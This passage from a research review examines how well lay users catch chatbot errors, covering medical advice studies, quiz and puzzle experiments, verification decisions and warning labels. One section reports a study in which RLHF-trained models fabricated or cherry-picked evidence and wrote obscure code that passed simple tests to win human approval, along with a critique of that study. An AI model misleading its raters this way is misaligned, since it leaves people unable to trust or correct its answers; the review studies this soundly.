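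The next table shows these results on the same scale as those from the medical answers and the quiz. The d′ values are approximate and were calculated from each study's averages. The quiz rows rest on the assumption that the published rates are shares of all 30 questions.

| Task | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |
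| Quiz, neutral chatbot (Pak and colleagues) | 17% | 9% | 0.4 |
| Quiz, polite chatbot (Pak and colleagues) | 33% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Reasoning with an omission (Park and colleagues) | 39% | 16% | 0.7 |
| Reasoning with an invented detail (Park and colleagues) | 66% | 16% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning with a contradiction (Park and colleagues) | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

The three studies tested different things, so small differences between rows mean little. The large gap is probably real, and it fits the difference between answers that lay people can check and those they can't. A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences. Participants could catch an invented detail by looking at the picture, but the patient asking about lung surgery had nothing comparable to look at. Noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there, which a lay user is likely not to know. If the chatbot tells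 the man on warfarin how to take ibuprofen but leaves out the risk of bleeding, every sentence in its answer could be true.

Even the higher rates may be too optimistic for everyday use, because participants in the reasoning study had to say whether there was an error, which chatbot users are not asked to do.

### The same text in a chat window, a voice and an encyclopedia

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the format of an answer affects how well people judge it. Across two experiments, 1,222 people received short texts on general knowledge. Some saw ChatGPT appear to type them out, some heard them from Alexa, and others read them as Wikipedia entries, all with the same wording. Half of the texts were accurate, and the rest contained several factual errors or contradicted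 themselves.

In every format, people on average found the accurate texts more credible than the faulty ones. In both experiments, they were worse at telling the two apart when they heard the texts than when they read them as an encyclopedia entry. The evidence on typed chat is weaker. People did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment, but the first found no significant difference. The paper's abstract says that people did better with static text than with both kinds of conversational agent, which is more than the first experiment supports.

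In the second experiment, Anderl and colleagues also removed the brand names for some participants, and the results stayed the same. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on what people think of ChatGPT or Wikipedia in particular. The experiments didn't measure what share of errors people noticed, because participants rated each text as a whole on a seven-point scale. Participants also watched a recording instead of talking to a chatbot, so they couldn't ask a follow-up question when something seemed odd.

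*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found a similar pattern with health texts. People rated the same false texts as more credible when presented as a conversation with a language model than as an article, though they still rated true texts above false ones. Texts formatted as a discussion forum received the highest ratings overall, which suggests that the conversational format matters more than whether the text appears to come from an AI. A format that makes people slightly worse at judging texts is a smaller problem than a subject they can't judge at all, but the two can occur together.

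### Looking for faults on purpose

In these experiments, people judged what the researchers showed them. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The participants held 551 conversations, in which they could ask whatever they liked and had a tool to help them probe the chatbot.

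The users often failed to find the problems they had expected. On average, they trusted the chatbot more afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

Someone who searched hard for problems and found none can reasonably trust a chatbot a little more. That added trust is harder to justify if the person found a problem or searched in a way that was unlikely to reveal one. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an article about the study, explains that many people looked for obvious faults, such as political favoritism or instructions for illegal acts. Developers test heavily for those faults. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb is not evidence that it will give correct entry rules for a particular country.

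This study can't provide a detection rate. The researchers didn't plant errors, so a participant who found none may have missed some or may have had a conversation without any. The study also covered bias and unfairness, not just factual mistakes. It does show that an afternoon of asking a chatbot trick questions can leave people more confident even though they haven't tested the answers they will later rely on.

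### Conversations that go wrong before there is an answer to judge

The largest of these experiments had people make medical decisions with a working chatbot. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind that choice.

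Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

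It would be a mistake to treat the whole drop from 94.9% to 34.5% as a failure to notice errors. It happened in two stages:

- **During the conversation:** the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, the right suggestion that a model could have made never reached the user.
- **After the conversation:** in another third or so of all cases, the model did mention a relevant condition but the user's final answer didn't include one.

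Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong in the first stage. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. People don't always know which symptoms matter. A doctor would ask, but these models often didn't make up for the missing information. The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

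The second stage comes closest to testing whether users could tell good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers listed 40% fewer conditions, an average of 1.33, but the share that were correct was only slightly higher, at 38.7%.

In 100 such conversations, the models would make about 221 suggestions, 75 correct and 146 wrong. Users would list about 133 conditions, 51 correct and 82 wrong. If all the listed conditions came from the chatbot, users kept 68% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. This estimate is rough because some users will have added their own ideas, but it is close to the d′ for the quiz with a neutral chatbot.

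A few users did much better. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake. One appears to have deliberately held back a symptom to see whether the conditions the model suggested would fit it. The test is clever because it needs no medical training and the model can't repeat back a symptom it hasn't been given. But it could be dangerous in a real emergency, since the missing symptom may be the one that should send the user to a hospital.

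The study has important limits because its participants were acting and better models have replaced all three that it tested. A person with a terrible headache may be more careful than a participant paid £2.25 to imagine one, or may be too frightened and ill to read a long answer. Participants were also given the whole scenario in writing, while real patients have to work out what they are feeling and could well give a chatbot even less information.

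### Do newer models ask for what is missing?

If part of the problem is incomplete information, a better chatbot could solve that part by asking questions, regardless of how well the user can detect errors. Tests from August 2026 suggest that models still often fail to ask them.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested how 11 models respond at each point in a medical conversation. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of cases, even with instructions that explained the task. They often recommended care before getting the information they needed.

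Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, examined the first reply more closely, using four cases they wrote that begin with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient in that case has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. In nine of 12 conversations, the patient received self-care advice before answering any questions. None of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about chronic illness or medication.

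A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the nine to zero, although it didn't reliably get the models to ask about the decisive facts. When a patient announced a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep and waiting it out, the models corrected it in eight of nine cases without any instruction. Four invented cases are only a demonstration, and neither of these tests involved real users.

Still, the vomiting case shows why getting better at spotting errors wouldn't be enough. Advice about fluids and bland food is a good answer to a question about food poisoning, but it is wrong for this patient because she has diabetes, which she hasn't mentioned. She can't find the mistake by reading the answer more carefully, because she would need to know that her diabetes matters.

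### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

All of these calculations require answers to be reliably marked right or wrong, which is harder for advice than for quiz questions. A 2026 dispute shows how much the marking can matter. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. They required it to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

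Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the test on six other models. They point out that the 51.6% comes from only four case descriptions, covering asthma and a complication of diabetes, which the original study had presented in 16 variants each. On the basic version of those four cases, the rate of under-triage changed with the format:

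| Format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in free text | 50% |

The free-text answers were better than the 50% figure suggests. Every answer counted as under-triage still told the patient to be seen the same day, and many also advised going to the emergency department if, for example, a home blood test gave a high reading. The graders had to assign this advice to one of four categories, and chose "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed some of the answers without seeing the grades disagreed with the official solution for the asthma case.

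An earlier version of the paper argued that models do better when patients can write naturally. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that general claim after the larger test, in which models did slightly worse with natural writing (78.7% correct, compared with 81.8% for the original format). They never tested ChatGPT Health itself, and because each format produced new answers, they can't say how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the grading. They do show that a single percentage from one format is a poor guide to how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

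In studies of users, some apparent failures to notice an error may therefore be disagreements about whether there was one. A user who follows the advice "get seen today, and go to emergency if your reading is high" would have missed a mistake under one scoring rule and acted sensibly under another. The criticism applies only partly to the British experiment, because its participants talked freely with the chatbots and the models could ask any number of questions. But its scores for the choice of action also required one best answer on a five-point scale. Its results on medical conditions are easier to interpret, because any item on the doctors' list counted as correct.

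### When people do better with a chatbot

People who miss a chatbot's errors can still benefit from using it. The students in the quiz went from 39% to nearly 70%. People with some training may gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis and none of the others did.

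Unlike lay users, these students had training that may have helped them know which findings to give the model, which suggestions to reject, or both. The trial differs from the British experiment in too many ways to tell how much of the better result came from that training. Still, the trial shows that people can sometimes get a model's knowledge out of it.

Success of this kind can also hide the problem from the user. In the quiz, students with the chatbot rated their knowledge of each topic higher than students without it did, before seeing the chatbot's answer to the question. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes two studies in which people using AI scored better than an unaided group but overestimated how well they had done. Offering them money for an accurate estimate didn't correct this.

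## Why are wrong answers believed and left unchecked?

In experiments, lay users accept most of the wrong answers they see, and lack of knowledge is only one reason. They could have caught some of these errors by doing simple arithmetic or visiting one website. So we need to explain both why a false answer seems true and why people who could check it often don't.

### Easy reading and good faith

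People tend to believe information more readily when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call *processing fluency*. A claim in plain words, or one they have met before, seems more believable than the same claim in a clumsy or unfamiliar form, and they rarely notice why. A chatbot's false answers are usually as easy to read as its true ones, so both seem more believable. This may help explain why participants in the HealthTap experiment doubted GPT-3's weaker answers less often than the doctors' answers, though the researchers didn't vary ease of reading on its own.

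People also presume that what others tell them is true, which deception researchers call a *truth default*. Listeners become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction, a nervous manner or an obvious motive to lie. The habit serves people well, since most everyday statements are honest and nobody could hold a conversation while demanding proof of each one. But the chatbot's answer about the passport gave the woman none of these warning signs, so she had no reason to doubt it.

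This account fits the finding that readers reported an error far more often when a model's reasoning contradicted itself than when it left out a step. Sperber and colleagues would object that people stay mildly on guard all the time. The two views lead to similar expectations about chatbot users, because a smooth answer with no motive behind it gives them little reason for suspicion, whether or not they were already on guard.

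### The doubt that users never see

Researchers can often use a language model's internal probabilities to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, but chatbots don't normally show such estimates. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured what users miss without them. For multiple-choice questions with options A to D, they took the probability the model assigned to its chosen option as its confidence. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

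Participants never saw these numbers. Each read the model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The next table shows the chance that a randomly picked correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one, which would be 50% with random guessing.

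| Model and task | Model's own confidence | Users who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

The users' scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as for students using the neutral chatbot in the quiz. The overconfidence is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot could reasonably have expected more correct answers.

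In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each response. The wording was unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and the explanation was long, short or missing. People trusted answers less when the wording was less certain, as they should. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with none.

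The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, that two carts stuck together after a collision move at the same velocity, it gave an irrelevant reason for doubt. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence.

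Matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but without a better source to consult, they had only their own knowledge to replace it with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

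### Training that rewards approval

Developers may also unintentionally make false answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, this training rewards the model for producing such answers.

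Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. People then judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

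The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On the story task, this acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained story model made up evidence or picked out evidence that supported its answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried, even when it was wrong.

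Later work has undermined these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text couldn't settle the question. The model that predicted the ratings wasn't given the stories at all. The model answering questions about the stories therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by sounding persuasive.

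When they trained a newer model with the full stories, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. However, they repeated only one of the three training setups, and not the part with human judges. They also accept the general idea, and note that training on user feedback has already led some commercial systems to mislead people. The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training makes chatbots mislead people, but it illustrates what can happen when neither the model nor its raters have the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

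### Puzzles that people could have solved

Ignorance can't explain every accepted error. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles they could check for themselves. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

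In three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

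Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants who opened the chat accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without help. The drop in puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a fairer measure, though it includes many cases in which participants never opened the chat. Assuming those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, its wrong answers lowered their success rate by about 27 percentage points.

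Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle made people worse at solving them alone, but those who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and also accepted slightly more of its right ones. By the measure used for the earlier studies, their d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just rejecting more answers, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

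Feedback didn't help the students in the earlier quiz, who had no way to work out who designed Hearst Castle. Motivation and feedback probably help most when people can test an answer for themselves.

### Who checks, and what they find

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people look up chatbot answers they aren't sure about when web search is a click away. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. Participants could use a search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot was neutral for half of the participants and warm for the rest, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!"

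Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether an answer was wrong made no measurable difference to whether people checked it.

The checks didn't help much either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but the difference was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The choice of wrong answers partly explains this result. For each question, the researchers used the misleading answer that came up most often in search results, so someone who searched could easily find the same mistake again. For example, when the question asked which country has the most forest per person, the wrong answer was French Guiana, which is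 part of France.

Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm rather than neutral, but the evidence is modest, and their accuracy on those questions didn't clearly differ between the two chatbots. A polite chatbot had the opposite effect in the earlier quiz, so it is too soon to say that a friendly tone makes people gullible.

Very few participants used the chatbot's own links. These made up 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened, although the chatbot's instructions required it to give links. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) report watching 16 academics use chatbots for research they had already planned. None of those using Gemini used its built-in double-check function, although academics have more practice at checking sources than most people do.

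Some users turn to chatbots to check information from other sources. In a survey of 475 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, about 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they had seen online (Alzghaibi, 2026, *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*). The patients were members of online support groups and probably use such tools more than other patients do. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle a doubt has little reason to check its reply.

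Searching the web can be a good way to check a chatbot's answer when the right answer is online. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people each rate nine chatbot answers, three of them accurate, three with minor errors and three with major errors. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it. Both groups with search results rated the false answers lower than the first group did. The people who searched for themselves also rated the accurate answers higher and were more confident in their judgments. Because the researchers required them to search, the experiment doesn't show how many people would do so on their own.

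Many people also use a chatbot's text without reading it closely. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip. Some of the information the chatbot gave was false. People who included more of the false information in their work tended to skip the task description and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Those who included less of it read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

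Some participants hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot that had made it, and then accepted it anyway. The study can't show that copying causes people to miss errors. The researchers set time limits that made participants need the chatbot's help, and someone who found a task hard might have both copied more and noticed fewer errors.

### What a check is worth

A check costs time and usually finds nothing wrong. In a simple model, it pays when

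*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *f* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from following a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the chance of an error is 5%, the check would find 60% of errors, and a mistake would cost $20. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.60 × $20 = $0.60. If it takes five minutes and the user values her time at $12 an hour, it costs $1, so she is better off skipping it. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the same check is worth $60.

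People decide badly when they misjudge one of these numbers. In the next table, the woman with the passport badly underestimates the chance of an error. She has booked a $1,500 trip and would need ten minutes to find the embassy's rule. The man on warfarin, who could call a pharmacist in the same time, estimates the chance correctly but thinks the worst outcome is an upset stomach. The table assumes that one in a hundred people who followed the bad advice would have a serious bleed, and that a bleed is as bad as losing $50,000, so the average loss is $500.

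| Situation | Chance of error | Chance the check finds it | Loss | Value of check | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport, as she sees it | 0.1% | 90% | $1,500 | $1.35 | $2 |
| Passport, actual figures | 5% | 90% | $1,500 | $67.50 | $2 |
| Warfarin, as he sees it | 5% | 90% | $20 | $0.90 | $2 |
| Warfarin, actual figures | 5% | 90% | $500 | $22.50 | $2 |

Both of them reason correctly from their own beliefs and skip a check that is worth more than ten times the effort it takes. The man on warfarin already knows that chatbots make mistakes, so telling him to be more careful in general might not help. He needs to know that this mistake could put him in the hospital.

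The model leaves out the harm a bad check can do. If the check in the $20 example also led the user to reject 2% of right answers, losing $20 each time, it would cost her another 0.95 × 0.02 × $20 = $0.38 on average, reducing the check's value from $0.60 to $0.22.

When 5% of answers are wrong, a user who can tell good answers from bad ones can treat the answers she doubts as more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose two users each doubt a quarter of the right answers they see. The one who is better at telling them apart (d′ = 1.2) doubts 70% of the wrong answers, so about 13% of the answers she doubts are wrong. In the $20 example, checking one of these is worth $1.54, more than the $1 cost of a five-minute check. The other user (d′ = 0.42) doubts only 40% of the wrong answers, so about 8% of the answers she doubts are wrong. Checking one is worth $0.93, too little to justify the check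 at these stakes.

### When it makes sense not to check

Leaving an answer unchecked can be reasonable. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and checks each for five minutes would spend 50 minutes a day mostly confirming answers she already had. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. The earlier drug-question example supports their view.

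The objection also applies to the experiments, because their participants had little to lose. In the puzzle experiment with rewards, suppose half of the chatbot's answers were wrong and working through a puzzle again would reveal 80% of the errors. Ignoring the lottery, a check would be worth an average of eight cents, which pays for 24 seconds of thought at $12 an hour. Some participants who accepted a wrong answer may have decided that the puzzle wasn't worth more effort.

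Low stakes can't explain all the results, though. In the web search experiment, a correct answer earned only ten pence, yet 82 people checked every question. They may have thought the researchers wanted them to, since each page had a search button and the browser extension was recording their visits. The share of people who check in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to the share who check at home, where nobody is watching and a mistake could ruin a vacation.

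Users usually have good reason not to check an answer if they would soon discover a mistake and it would do little harm. But to judge this, they need a fair idea of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. This is hardest to estimate on subjects such as drugs and law, where they may never find out about a mistake.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

As chatbots improve, users will see fewer errors and may also catch a smaller share of them. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, began with radar operators, who missed more signals the longer they watched. People who search images for targets, such as airport security staff checking X-rays of bags, also tend to miss a larger share when targets are rare. Their attention drifts, they stop searching sooner, and they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target.

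Demanding stronger evidence before doubting an answer can be reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose that a proportion *p* of answers are wrong and that missing an error is ten times as bad as doubting a right answer. By the signal detection theory introduced earlier, a user should doubt an answer when the level of suspicion it arouses is at least (1 − *p*) / (10*p*) times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. That ratio is 0.9 if 10% of answers are wrong and 9.9 if 1% are. The next table shows the result for a user with a d′ of 1.2 who always sets her threshold this way.

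| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers she doubts | Right answers she doubts | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 25 |
| 3% | 35% | 6% | 19 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.6% | 9 |

Her attention and her ability to judge answers are the same in every row. As the chatbot improves, she misses fewer errors in total, but the number she misses falls only to about a third, while the number the chatbot makes falls to a tenth. If her attention also drifts, the gain will be smaller still.

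Chatbot experiments support only part of this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

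People who see fewer errors rely on a tool more, but participants adjusted less than one might expect. When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, a drop of 44%, bids fell by only 22%. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do that. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to worry people more than failures on complicated ones, but they found no significant difference.

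This experiment measured willingness to use a tool whose failures were obvious. A direct test of the vigilance effect would vary how often a chatbot gives wrong answers and measure the share that users fail to notice. Most experiments on detection have used far higher error rates than people meet in everyday use. The chatbot was wrong on 30% of the quiz questions, about half of the puzzles and half of the web search questions. If rarity makes chatbot errors harder to notice, as it does for items in X-rays of bags, then even the low detection rates in these studies overestimate the share of errors that users would notice from a chatbot that is wrong one time in a hundred.

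## Do warnings and user training help?

Companies can't make every user an expert, but they can warn users about errors or teach them where errors are likely. There are four common ways to do this:

| Method | Example | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Skepticism about all answers, leading to verification |
| Warning attached to one answer | A line below the answer asking the user to verify it | Skepticism about that answer, leading to verification |
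| Advice to see a professional | "Ask a pharmacist before you combine these drugs." | Verification with a better source before relying on the answer |
| Teaching users where the system fails | "Chatbots often give entry rules that are out of date." | Skepticism about certain kinds of question |

All four should make users rely less on wrong answers. They can also make users reject right ones, so a trial needs to measure both effects.

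A standing notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help a user tell which is which. It may still correct her idea of how often chatbots make mistakes, or get her to read more closely. That might have been enough to prompt the woman with the passport to check the answer, but not the man on warfarin, who had misjudged how harmful a mistake could be, not how likely it was.

### ChatGPT's standing notice

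*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases. They then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

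The trial is weak evidence about lay users. Medical students have some knowledge to support their own diagnosis, and those in the trial followed ChatGPT so rarely that the notice could not have reduced their reliance much. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice or discourages them from following correct advice. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the notice could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%.

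Lay people did see the same notice in an experiment by Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They divided 603 American adults into six groups. Several groups read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One of them saw ChatGPT's notice after the article, and another read a 174-word passage before it explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims.

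The notice did not change people's trust in AI or their agreement with the article's claims. The agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but people who read it agreed with the article about as much as those who had no warning.

In a second experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues compared a longer warning about AI with a short correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarized the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced agreement with the article, while the warning alone had no clear effect. People who received both agreed with the article's claims about as little as a control group that never saw its misleading arguments.

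Neither experiment included an accurate article on the same subject, so they can't show whether the warnings also made people doubt true information. Agreement with statements about tax cuts also depends partly on political values. This kind of correction would be hard to add to a chatbot's answers, because someone must already know that an answer is wrong and why, and a provider that knew this could fix the answer instead.

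### A warning with every answer

A warning did help in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, an experiment by Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024). They showed each of 419 people 18 questions with answers. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. For example, when asked what color the sun is from space, the chatbot answered white, pale violet or "a brilliant shade of neon green". For about half of the participants, every answer carried a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

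| Type of answer | Accuracy rating out of 5, no warning | Accuracy rating out of 5, with warning | Recognized as false, no warning | Recognized as false, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

People given the warning rated false answers lower, but not true ones, so they had become slightly better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. They still failed to recognize about two thirds of the subtle falsehoods.

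In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how people used advice from GPT-4o. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. Some of the advice was good and some was bad. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know the full context.

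Bo and colleagues found that, on the logic questions, people who saw the reminder switched to the chatbot's wrong answers less often, without becoming less willing to switch to its right ones. Their final scores, however, did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no reminder.

In the jar task, the reminder made people move less toward the chatbot's estimate but didn't help them distinguish good estimates from bad ones, so the effect was closer to general distrust than to better error detection.

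### Why the trials disagree

Reminding people to check is more useful when they have some way of checking. Participants could reread a logic question and test the chatbot's argument against it, but they couldn't count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Many people also know enough to doubt a neon green sun. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their readers distrusted AI after the warning but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article.

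The trials also measured different things. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of each answer, which prompts them to think about accuracy even without a warning, and chatbot users aren't asked to do this. Before each rating, participants could like, dislike or share the answer. The warning led them to dislike more of the false answers but had no significant effect on how many they liked or shared. Sharing isn't a good measure of belief, since someone might share the neon green sun because it is funny. Still, the result shows that people can lower their opinion of an answer without treating it very differently.

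Measuring people's general trust in AI doesn't show whether they will accept a particular answer. A person can agree that chatbots are unreliable and still accept the next answer because it sounds right. A survey that found lower trust after a warning would therefore be poor evidence that people had become safer users.

### Advice to see a doctor

Advice to consult a professional is more practical than a general warning because it names a better source. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested a related message with simulated voice assistants. Their 32 participants each asked four questions about medication and always received advice that could harm the person in the scenario. In one scenario, a person on a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant suggested drugs such as Advil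 (ibuprofen) and aspirin.

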